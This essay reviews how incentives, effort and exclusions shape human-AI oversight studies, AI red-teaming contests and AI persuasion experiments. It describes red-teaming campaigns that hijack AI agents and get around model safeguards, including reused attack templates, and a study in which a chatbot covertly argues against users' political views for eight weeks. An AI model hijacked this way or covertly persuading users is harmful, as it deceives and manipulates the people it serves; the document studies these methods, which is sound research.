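Participants who saw the AI's verdicts tended to follow them, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Removing the verdict works like a forcing step, because participants can't save effort by accepting it.

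All forms of help made participants slower, but slower work wasn't always more accurate. People who saw only search results, without selected quotations, took the longest, yet they were right 68.7% of the time, barely more than people without help. Another group saw the AI argue for both verdicts and was right 64.9% of the time. This group had at least twice as much text to read as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some participants ignored it.

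To test whether money would help, the researchers repeated three of the conditions, adding a bonus equal to participants' hourly pay for anyone who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. Participants worked more slowly, but unassisted accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. Accuracy with quoted evidence fell from 73.3% to 72.4%, and accuracy with the AI's reasoning and verdicts also fell slightly.

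The bonus did not reduce over-reliance either. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate than unassisted participants offered the same bonus. This conflicts with the maze experiments, where money made people less willing to accept wrong answers.

The one sign of a benefit was that, on the sentences the AI got wrong, the accuracy of unassisted participants rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. These participants never saw the AI's verdicts, so the rise was not due to reduced over-reliance. Those sentences were harder for people, and the bonus may have helped most where extra effort could improve accuracy most. But the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating.

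### Why the bonus made so little difference

The bonus could double a participant's pay, but the 80% accuracy threshold made it a weak reward for extra effort. Participants rated about 14 sentences an hour. Someone with a 67% chance of being right on each sentence has about an 11% chance of getting at least 12 out of 14 right and earning the bonus. If they work harder and raise their accuracy to 72%, that chance rises to about 20%. The extra effort is therefore worth about 9% of an hour's pay on average.

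The rule also made it profitable to do less work. A participant with 67% accuracy who rates only six sentences needs to get five right, and has about a 36% chance of doing so. Slowing down could therefore more than triple their chance of a bonus without improving their accuracy. Participants did slow down, but they may have done so to take more care, as instructed.

Effort may also have been high before the researchers offered a bonus. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. A tutorial explained why fact-checking matters, and participants had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly. If these measures had already persuaded most people to try, a bonus could add little effort. Participants still followed the AI's wrong verdicts, which suggests that people don't over-rely on AI only to save effort.

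Skill may also limit accuracy. Higher pay for accuracy won't make participants more accurate if they can't find a relevant source or judge whether it is reliable. Quoted evidence raised accuracy by six points, which fits the idea that participants lacked information more than motivation.

The experiment's estimate of the bonus's effect is too imprecise to show which explanation is right. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8, so the bonus may have done nothing or may have helped unassisted participants as much as the evidence did.

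### The effect of practice

Accuracy improved much more between waves of the study than with the bonus. Unassisted participants were right on 75.1% of all sentences in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. On the 280 difficult sentences, their accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third, about the same as less experienced participants achieved with quoted evidence.

As participants improved, AI help became less useful. In the third wave, quoted evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI's accuracy on these sentences was still only 60.5%, so following it would lower participants' accuracy more now that they had improved.

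Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, both on this task and on similar tasks for other teams. But they did not randomly assign anyone to practise, and the people who kept coming back may have been better from the start. If a fifth of the first-wave participants were guessing and got half of the sentences right, the others must have averaged about 81.4%. Accuracy would then have risen by more than six points if the guessers had left before the third wave, even with no learning.

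The same uncertainty affects the study's best result. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes of people who saw quoted evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted votes. The researchers opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge experience may have contributed. They could randomly assign some new recruits to several practice sessions, then test everyone on the same sentences and count those who dropped out, to separate the effect of practice from that of selection. The debate panel that trained for five weeks also had no untrained comparison group.

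### Making people work on part of the problem

The follow-up study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods work on other tasks, using questions on science, long stories, factual research and deception by people or AI systems. On questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, unassisted Prolific participants were right 28.4% of the time. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised accuracy to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

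Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People gained mostly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions. The experiment gave little evidence that having two answers to compare made them think harder about both or get better at catching the AI's mistakes.

In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and participants had to answer those where its confidence was below 80%. The AI then combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 49.2% for factual research but fell from 36.1% to 16.7% for graduate-level science questions. For detecting deception, none of the combined answers were correct. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions directed people to what a conversation was about instead of whether someone was being deceptive. The figures are uncertain because there were at most 46 test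 questions of each kind. Still, the deception result shows that participants can do everything a study requires and still work on the wrong problem.

### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

People may also put their effort mainly into looking for support for what they already believe (confirmation bias). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always.

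In the first study, 192 Prolific participants answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone was right on 75% of the questions.

The researchers told a random half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, on top of £18.16 for about an hour's work. Knowing about it had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the AI's answer. But this was a poor test of whether money makes judges more careful, because the bonus did not depend on their answers and they could not tell whether trying harder would bring them closer to it. To earn it, a participant had to question the AI in a way that, when GPT-3.5 imitated it, raised the model's accuracy on 72 other questions by at least 10 percentage points. Nobody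 succeeded, though the best participant's approach raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

The exclusion rules may also have hidden an effect. Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. If the promise of money stopped some people from rushing, this rule would have made the two groups look more alike by removing people who rushed in the group that wasn't promised money.

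Changing the format had a clearer effect. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it only tentatively supports making people consider an alternative.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited people who were more likely to make an effort. The 106 freelancers, from the online marketplace Upwork, had all completed a short version of the task promptly and diligently. They each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. The researchers paid them $17.50 per question. Half also received research suggestions written by the AI, but these did not improve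 their accuracy.

After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Because they were not simply clicking through, this is some of the strongest evidence that people can over-rely on AI even when they make a real effort. However, a screen recording can't show whether someone was looking for evidence against the answer or just for confirmation, and the questions were difficult enough that honest research could have turned up misleading support.

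In the second of two waves, the researchers added $15 for every correct answer, almost doubling the pay for that question. Accuracy in the two groups was 72% and 74% in the first wave, and 75% and 74% in the second. Confidence in wrong AI answers still rose after research. However, the researchers did not assign the bonus randomly, and they changed other instructions at the same time, such as letting people spend longer on each question, though few did.

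The cost-benefit account can explain why even $15 had so little effect. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always accepted its answer would earn an average bonus of $11.25 per question. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers were right 73% of the time, which would have earned them an average of $10.95. A bonus for accuracy gives people no reason to overrule an AI that is at least as accurate as they are, unless they can tell when it is wrong.

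The ten unassisted people's scores varied much more than the others'. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Seeing the AI's answers may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones. This is a guess based on ten people who were not randomly assigned, but their scores suggest that an average can hide some very capable overseers.

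### Choosing what to pay for

Researchers rarely explain how they choose their payments. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on people making decisions with AI, published up to 2023. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, usually set by rule of thumb. Only 12 discussed the payments' possible effects, and only five discussed how participants learned about them. The few experiments that varied payments had mixed results. In one, rewards affected over-reliance, while in another, the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model.

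Some bonuses are worth much less to the average participant than the advertised amount. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) offered $10 for the best submission on each of three tasks. With 162 participants, that averages about $0.06 per person per task. Someone who doesn't expect to win has almost no financial reason to try harder.

Kaur and colleagues advise researchers to decide which behaviour they want to encourage before choosing a payment. In an oversight study, that is usually telling the AI's correct answers from its mistakes, which a flat payment for accuracy may not reward. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of questions with two possible answers. If each correct answer earns $1, a judge who accepts everything earns an average of $0.75 per question. A researcher could instead pay $1 for a correct answer when the AI is right and $3 when it is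 wrong. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and guessing would then all earn an average of $0.75, so a judge could do better only by telling the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. Researchers would need to check that participants understood the rule, and they could use it only on questions with known answers.

Paying more might also make people less interested in the task. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on financial rewards, citing a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Children who had been promised a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than those who received an unexpected reward or none, and the drawings they made for the reward were slightly worse.

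This evidence is a poor guide to a single paid session of fact-checking. The children liked drawing before anyone offered them a reward, and the main effect appeared after the rewards stopped. Few people would check chatbot sentences for fun, and most studies don't need participants to continue after payment ends. The argument is stronger for long projects, or for participants who volunteer because they care about the subject. Santy and colleagues accept that small, well-designed payments can help people get started.

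### How exclusions can change the conclusion

Researchers' choice of which participants to keep can also influence their results. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* recruited 493 people to decide whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants were randomly told that the detector was either 54% or 89% accurate. Exclusions left 373 people, with many of the exclusions based on a closing question that asked participants to recall the detector's accuracy.

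Among those 373 people, the effect of the AI's confidence depended on its overall accuracy and whether it had called a statement a lie. This three-way pattern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the participants they had excluded. They concluded that attention mattered, which is plausible because people who ignored the task would have diluted the pattern.

But the recall question was about the detector's accuracy, which the researchers had varied. Someone who read every statement and relied on their own judgement might forget the accuracy figure because they had not used it. Excluding such people leaves those most likely to respond to the figure. Excluding people after treatment also carried the usual risk of bias. The researchers could have tested attention without removing anyone by asking about the figure before the first statement and letting people reread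 it until they answered correctly.

Asking participants how hard they tried would not have helped much. The remaining participants rated their motivation at about 8.7 out of 10, whichever accuracy figure they had seen, and their ratings did not predict how far they departed from the AI's judgements.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an unreliable AI assistant could help people who lacked the knowledge or time to answer difficult questions. One group of five took exam questions, and another group of five answered questions about a long story within five minutes. The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing far better without the AI than the other four. The person excluded from the exam group scored 84%, against an average of 57% for the others, and the person excluded from the story group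 scored 89%, against 49%.

Bowman and colleagues had a good reason to exclude skilled people, because the experiment required participants who knew less than the AI. But the exclusions also lowered the unassisted scores used for comparison. Among those who remained, average accuracy on the exam questions rose from 57.2% without the AI to 75.4% with it, a gain of 18.2 points. If the excluded person, who scored 84% without the AI, had scored the same with it, the average gain for all five would have been 14.6 points. For the stories, the same assumption reduces the gain from 28.2 points to 22.6. The AI would still have helped a great deal, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing skilled people makes it harder to notice when assistance fails. A separate test beforehand would have let them choose suitable participants without using the experiment's results.

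Effort may have affected the comparison too. Participants answered all 100 assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones. The researchers point out that learning during the first half would make the AI look less helpful. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, because people would be more tired when they worked alone. Participants earned at least $20 an hour and nothing extra for correct answers, but they sent the researchers pages of questions and comments, so there is little sign that they stopped trying.

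A long conversation also doesn't show that people were good at questioning the AI. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly if they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Harder questions could have led to longer conversations. Many participants may also have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew the subject and accepting the AI's when they didn't. If people gained mainly by combining their knowledge with the AI's, the benefit could disappear as AI systems come to know everything their overseers know.

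Morabito and colleagues took more care to keep their results from influencing whom they excluded. Before participants used a chatbot, the researchers either described it accurately or made it sound better or worse than it was. They reviewed every submission by hand before analysing any outcomes, without knowing which description the person had received. They removed ten people for automated or low-effort participation and recruited replacements.

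Reviewing submissions in this way prevents researchers from excluding people because they spoil a result, but the experiment can still affect who looks lazy. When the task was to invent funny acronyms, people told that the chatbot was better than it was sent shorter messages than people told it was worse, and their submissions were about twice as similar to the chatbot's wording (0.32 compared with 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1). A reviewer who treats short messages and copied answers as signs of low effort would therefore tend to remove more people from the first group, even without knowing which group they were in. With only ten exclusions, any bias was probably small, but the risk grows when researchers remove a quarter of their sample, as in the lie-detector study.

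## Low effort and gaming in red-teaming campaigns

In a fact-checking or debate study, researchers know the right answers and can count how often judges find them, but in red-teaming they have no known set of failures to check testers against. If a tester spends an hour attacking an AI system without getting it to misbehave, the system may be safe or the tester may not have tried very hard.

If a fault appears in 2% of serious attempts, 100 serious attempts have an 87% chance of exposing it. If 80 of the 100 attempts are instead half-hearted repeats that could never expose it, the chance falls to 33%, but the researchers will still report 100 attempts.

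A claim that a model resisted attack depends on how hard people tried, but low effort doesn't invalidate the attacks that succeeded. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a contest hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. At least one attack worked on each of the 13 models, and that finding would stand even if most of the attempts had been careless.

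Rule-gaming is harder to prevent among red-teamers than among survey respondents. Researchers recruit red-teamers to look for loopholes, and people who are good at that may well look for them in the payment rules too.

### Fill-in-the-blank attacks at Anthropic

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks for Anthropic from 324 American crowdworkers, 307 of them on MTurk. In each task, a worker held five conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. The researchers asked workers to be creative and had them describe their plan before each conversation.

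Some workers nevertheless reused a fill-in-the-blank request for an insult, changing only its target and its first letter. This let a worker produce hundreds of attempts from one idea. MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task and could finish at least two tasks an hour, which comes to at least $15 an hour. A worker who used the template to finish each task in ten minutes would have made at least $45 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues blame this incentive, though they don't say how many of the attacks came from templates.

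About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so their habits could have shaped the whole dataset. The researchers adjusted for differences between workers and found that their main comparisons between AI models still held. They had also assigned models to workers at random, so low effort was unlikely to make one model look much safer than another.

The adjustment can't make up for attacks that nobody tried, though. The researchers found no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data included some code. When staff tested the models informally, they also found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the released data.

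### What 1,000 attempts can hide

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts using only 50 distinct ideas. They use one idea, a template, 510 times and each of the other 49 ten times. Those 49 work 10% of the time.

If the template works 80% of the time, it produces 408 successes and the other ideas produce 49, for a reported success rate of 45.7%. If the template never works, the reported rate is 4.9%. The average success rate per idea is 11.4% in the first case and 9.8% in the second. The reported rate therefore depends mostly on which template a few busy workers happened to choose.

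Repetition also weakens claims of coverage. Suppose all 1,000 attempts fail. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the highest success rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, after a run of failures:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent tests.

Suppose 1,000 attempts to break an AI system all fail, but they use only 50 different ideas. If each attempt had been an independent idea, researchers could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of such ideas would work. If repeating an idea always gives the same result, they have only 50 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 6%. AI systems vary their answers, so repeats do provide some information, but only about the repeated idea. Even the 6% limit assumes that the 50 ideas are a random sample of what attackers might try, while people paid by the task may choose whatever is quickest to write.

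Published success rates also depend on what researchers count as one attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on another Gray Swan contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper's average success rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt.

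### Paying by the task, hour, finding or rank

Researchers can't pay red-teamers a bonus for choosing the right answer, as they can with judges in debate studies. They have to base the pay on something else, and each option gives red-teamers a different way to earn more.

| Payment for | How to earn more | What earns nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | Finish conversations faster | Following up an attack that nearly worked |
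| Each hour | Work more hours | Trying harder within the hour |
| Each accepted finding | Submit many findings that barely qualify | Careful testing that finds no fault |
| Rank in a contest | Score more points than rivals | Good work by people who finish far down the list |

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the first two schemes. They collected ordinary conversations and red-teaming attempts for the same company, relying on about 30 regular workers. Roughly half came from MTurk, where they were paid per task, and the rest from Upwork, where researchers can easily pay by the hour. The MTurk workers produced 80% to 85% of the weekly data.

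Bai and colleagues say that MTurk workers accepted more work and that payment per task encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to reward very high-quality conversations on Upwork. But they didn't randomly assign people to a payment scheme, so the speed difference may partly reflect who uses each platform. Hourly pay also doesn't guarantee effort, since a worker can type slowly while thinking about something else.

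Payment per finding gives people a reason to keep trying until something works. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where 495 people looked for flaws in an open AI model. They submitted 200 reports over two days and won $7,400. The organisers wanted evidence of systematic faults, but many participants submitted single examples of the model misbehaving. During the first day, the judges introduced payments of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic evidence.

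Ten small examples, which participants could mass-produce, paid as much as one thorough investigation. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the most common type of entry. Participants could still earn $500 by showing that such an attack worked in general.

The small payments did have a benefit. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected single examples, but persisted after winning some of the $50 payments. The engineer later produced more systematic work and earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early money. They recommend keeping some reward for small findings but limiting how many people can claim it.

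Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, $86,000 of the $171,800 in prizes went to the people who broke the most targets, and $45,000 was to be shared among all successful attacks. In the rules' example, 3,000 successes would split $15,000, making each worth $5. If the maximum of 15,000 successes qualified, each would be worth $1. Participants also had to earn at least $100 in total before receiving any money, so a newcomer with a few successes could receive nothing, although the organisers set aside $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed.

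Minor scoring rules can also change how people work. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry association GSMA, failed attempts carry no penalty, but the organisers break ties by the share of submissions that succeed. This gives people near the top of the table a reason to submit only attacks that are likely to work, even though researchers might learn more from a risky new idea.

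Participation figures are weak evidence of how hard contestants tried. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, helped run an earlier DEF CON event in 2023 and reported on it in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary, which lists 2,244 participants, over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, and graphics processors as prizes for the winners. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives a message count that averages roughly ten per conversation. Most people may have persisted, or a few enthusiasts may have raised the average. The success rate wouldn't show how hard they tried either, because some of the eight models had little safety training and others had extra layers of protection.

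### How much the instructions matter

Red-teaming exercises also differ in their length, participants, pay and instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works, of which 38 involved human testers. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organisers recruited members of the public, while others wanted doctors or security professionals. One study paid $38 for a short session, and another paid experts $2,000 for ten hours. Some instructions only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others defined each type of harm and listed forbidden actions.

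Because the exercises differ in so many ways, we can't learn much about which group tried harder by comparing their success rates. Feffer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only the instructions. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, rewrote them to target different risks, and gave the 45 resulting versions to an AI attacker. The attacker generated 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried them on five models.

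Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of risk altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). So two campaigns with equally motivated testers could report quite different results because their organisers wrote different instructions.

The experiment can't show how instructions affect human effort. The AI attacker produced 100 attacks whether the instructions were clear, confusing or dull, while a person might skim long instructions or quit. It was also unpaid, so it had no reason to finish quickly. Examples could affect people differently, because they may copy them to save time. That might raise the success rate but reduce the number of new ideas. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't replace research with human participants.

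### Rewarding new ideas without punishing useful repetition

Organisers can make templates less profitable by refusing to pay for duplicates, but they have to decide what counts as a duplicate. In the UK AISI contest, a successful attack counted once per participant, model and target behaviour, so people couldn't score repeatedly for the same behaviour on the same model. But with 22 models and 44 behaviours, one template that worked everywhere could still have counted 968 times.

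The organisers set a stricter rule for over-refusals, which are harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. Each participant's entries had to differ meaningfully from one another, even across models and behaviours. If the same rule had covered attacks, reusing a template on a new target would have earned nothing.

Software can help identify duplicates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* converted successful one-message attacks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then linked attacks on different behaviours if their similarity was above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The resulting clusters revealed shared templates, some of which worked on several models and many behaviours with only small changes.

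An attack that works almost everywhere is one of the most important things a red team can find, but scoring by novelty would discount most attacks in a cluster of similar ones as padding. Organisers could pay a large reward for the first attack in a cluster and a smaller one for showing how widely it works. People would still need to check the clusters, because participants can disguise a reused template by having a chatbot reword it, and different attacks may be worded similarly.

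Repetition is also necessary to prove that a fault is systematic. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the 2024 prize for best single submission describes finding eight prompts that led the model to give false legal information. The judges asked for 20, so the winner wrote 12 more, partly by asking about different legal documents that didn't exist. All 20 prompts tested much the same idea, but together they showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole type of work. Researchers should count attempts to measure how reliably a fault occurs, and distinct ideas to measure how many kinds of fault testers looked for.

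Sharing findings can help participants avoid duplicate work, but it can also lead them to copy each other. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing successful reports during an event, so that people can see what others have found and what a good report looks like. Gray Swan instead required participants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest. Secrecy prevents copying, but several people may spend hours on the same idea without knowing it.

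### Independent review

Someone other than the tester should decide whether an attack succeeded, especially if the tester is paid for success. Ganguli and colleagues had workers rate their own attacks, then asked three reviewers to rate a sample of 1,000. Agreement between the four ratings was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. With so much disagreement, an organiser who pays per success will reject some successful attacks and pay for some failed ones.

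Bai and colleagues also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who chose difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because it was harder to say which of the AI's replies was better. Paying people according to those scores would have rewarded easy topics. The researchers instead identified the 20 or so workers who had produced about 80% of the data and read samples of their conversations, looking for sophistication and variety. This is a quick way to catch templates, since workers who rely on them usually produce a lot of data.

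The UK AISI contest used AI judges for instant decisions and let participants appeal to human experts. Appeals can correct wrongly rejected attacks, but participants have no reason to appeal when their attack is wrongly accepted. Organisers could address this by having people check a random sample of accepted attacks.

McGregor and colleagues used a quicker first check to return weak reports before a full review. The event's software also recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't make a fault look more common by hiding failed attempts. When the judges checked some reports against these records, they found claims that didn't match the data. McGregor and colleagues would exclude people who make such claims from a commercial programme, and they recommend tracking participants' past performance.

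Organisers can also ask people to explain their work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes how RitzSec, an online security contest, enforced a rule against solutions produced entirely by AI. Teams eligible for prizes had to explain their solutions in writing, and the organisers interviewed the top teams about the hardest problems. They treated suspiciously fast solutions as a reason to investigate, but not as enough evidence for a ban. They banned about 100 teams. RitzSec wasn't an AI red-teaming contest, but a short interview could also show whether a red-teamer understands why an attack worked.

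### Expertise and wellbeing

Experts can recognise harm that a crowdworker would miss. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether workers who asked for dangerous chemical instructions knew enough to judge the answers. The DEF CON winner argues that testing legal advice takes lawyers. But expertise doesn't guarantee effort, and even enthusiastic experts may all test for the same kind of problem. At the 2024 DEF CON event, most reports were about getting around the model's safeguards, although its documentation made many other claims that participants could have tested.

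Experts also cost more. The $2,000 study paid $200 an hour, over 13 times the $15 an MTurk worker could earn at Anthropic's lowest rate. A sensible compromise is to have a large group search widely, then pay a few specialists to investigate the group's most promising findings and the subjects the group avoided.

Red-teamers can spend hours reading about abuse, violence or self-harm, and those who become distressed may leave, choose milder topics or use a template to finish sooner. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, encouraged breaks and let them choose their own topics. This was the right way to treat them, but it means that a lack of attacks on a disturbing subject is no evidence that the model handles it safely. Organisers can ask for volunteers to cover such subjects instead of assigning people to them.

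Specialists in online safety advised Ganguli and colleagues to pay by the hour, because strict quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. Hourly pay also means that workers don't earn more by rushing. The researchers followed this advice for reviewers, paying them at least $20 an hour, but not for the MTurk workers who wrote most of the attacks.

The reviewers seemed to cope well. In 49 survey responses from a pool of 15 people, "upset" averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and "attentive" scored highest of the ten feelings, at 1.73. However, the survey was optional, and the reviewers had a group chat with the researchers and could skip disturbing conversations. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about how an MTurk worker would feel after working alone to write attacks for $7.50 a task.

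## Audiences and overseers outside paid studies

Researchers can also get more attention from participants than people give in ordinary life. Few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot without being paid, and employees who check an AI's work rarely have to pass a comprehension quiz first. A study of fully attentive participants may therefore measure persuasion or oversight under conditions that are rare outside studies.

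### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three American states, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks quietly arguing against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The researchers limited it to one or two sentences of argument per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. During the final survey, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

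The hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more precise index of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so a difference in dropout rates can't explain the gap.

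The researchers paid participants, including $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, but let them talk about whatever they liked. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

### Attention and the other differences

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had seen one, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. People who never saw a mention had no argument to ignore, so they shouldn't be counted as inattentive.

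Velez and colleagues corrected for this with the complier formula. Being assigned to hidden persuasion raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. That is twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only a small part of the gap.

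The two conditions also differed in the amount of argument and the delay before the survey. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation and 212 in an open one. People took the survey immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among those who had an opening for a hidden argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.14 standard deviations after correction for compliance. This suggests that some of the effect had faded, but the researchers selected these people by what they talked about after assignment, so the comparison could be biased.

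Politeness could also have widened the gap, since participants answered the same questions just before and after the open conversation. Openness alone is unlikely to have made the conversation more persuasive, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim roughly halved its effect. Their experiment used only policies that ranked in about the top third for persuasiveness in an earlier study, so the effects may be larger than for a typical policy.

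Inattention probably explains some of the remaining difference. Someone who wants help with a job application has little reason to dwell on an aside about basic income. If inattention explained the whole difference between 0.068 and 0.36, the dilution formula would imply that about 81% of the people who received an argument ignored it. Nobody tested whether participants had read those sentences, so the experiment can't show whether that many ignored them.

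Repeating the asides didn't seem to make them more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening for an aside. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes shifted no more. A difference of about one conversation is too small to show what heavy repetition would do.

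A smaller experiment on the same platform, run before the main one, suggests that it matters whether people are made to discuss the subject. Participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version improved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This effect was about five times that of the hidden arguments, although the subject was different. A cleaner test would show the same 54 words to people who had come to discuss incomes and to people who had asked for a recipe, then survey both groups after the same delay.

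Paid survey-takers may also be easier to persuade than other people. When the team tested open conversations about basic income on Prolific, the effect was 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters. The settings weren't identical, so the participants may not be the only reason for the difference.

### How many people would choose the conversation?

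In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because every participant has to receive the message. To study the first step, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but users sent at least one message in only 55 conversations, about one for every 264 accounts.

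A second campaign offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 248 took the survey. Only 102 of those (41%) sent the chatbot a message, and 73 sent at least two. The average effect of such a campaign depends heavily on whom the researcher counts. The table uses an assumed effect of 5 percentage points on support for a policy among people who write at least one message, and zero for everyone else. Chen and colleagues found roughly a 5-point effect after five weeks in a survey experiment.

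| People included in the average | Number | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Those who wrote to the chatbot | 102 | 5 points |
| Everyone who took the survey | 248 | 2.1 points |
| Everyone who saw the advertisement | 8,253 | 0.06 points |

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. But they assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median was 14%. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They also acknowledge that people recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta, so the chatbot would probably lose some of its effect in real life too.

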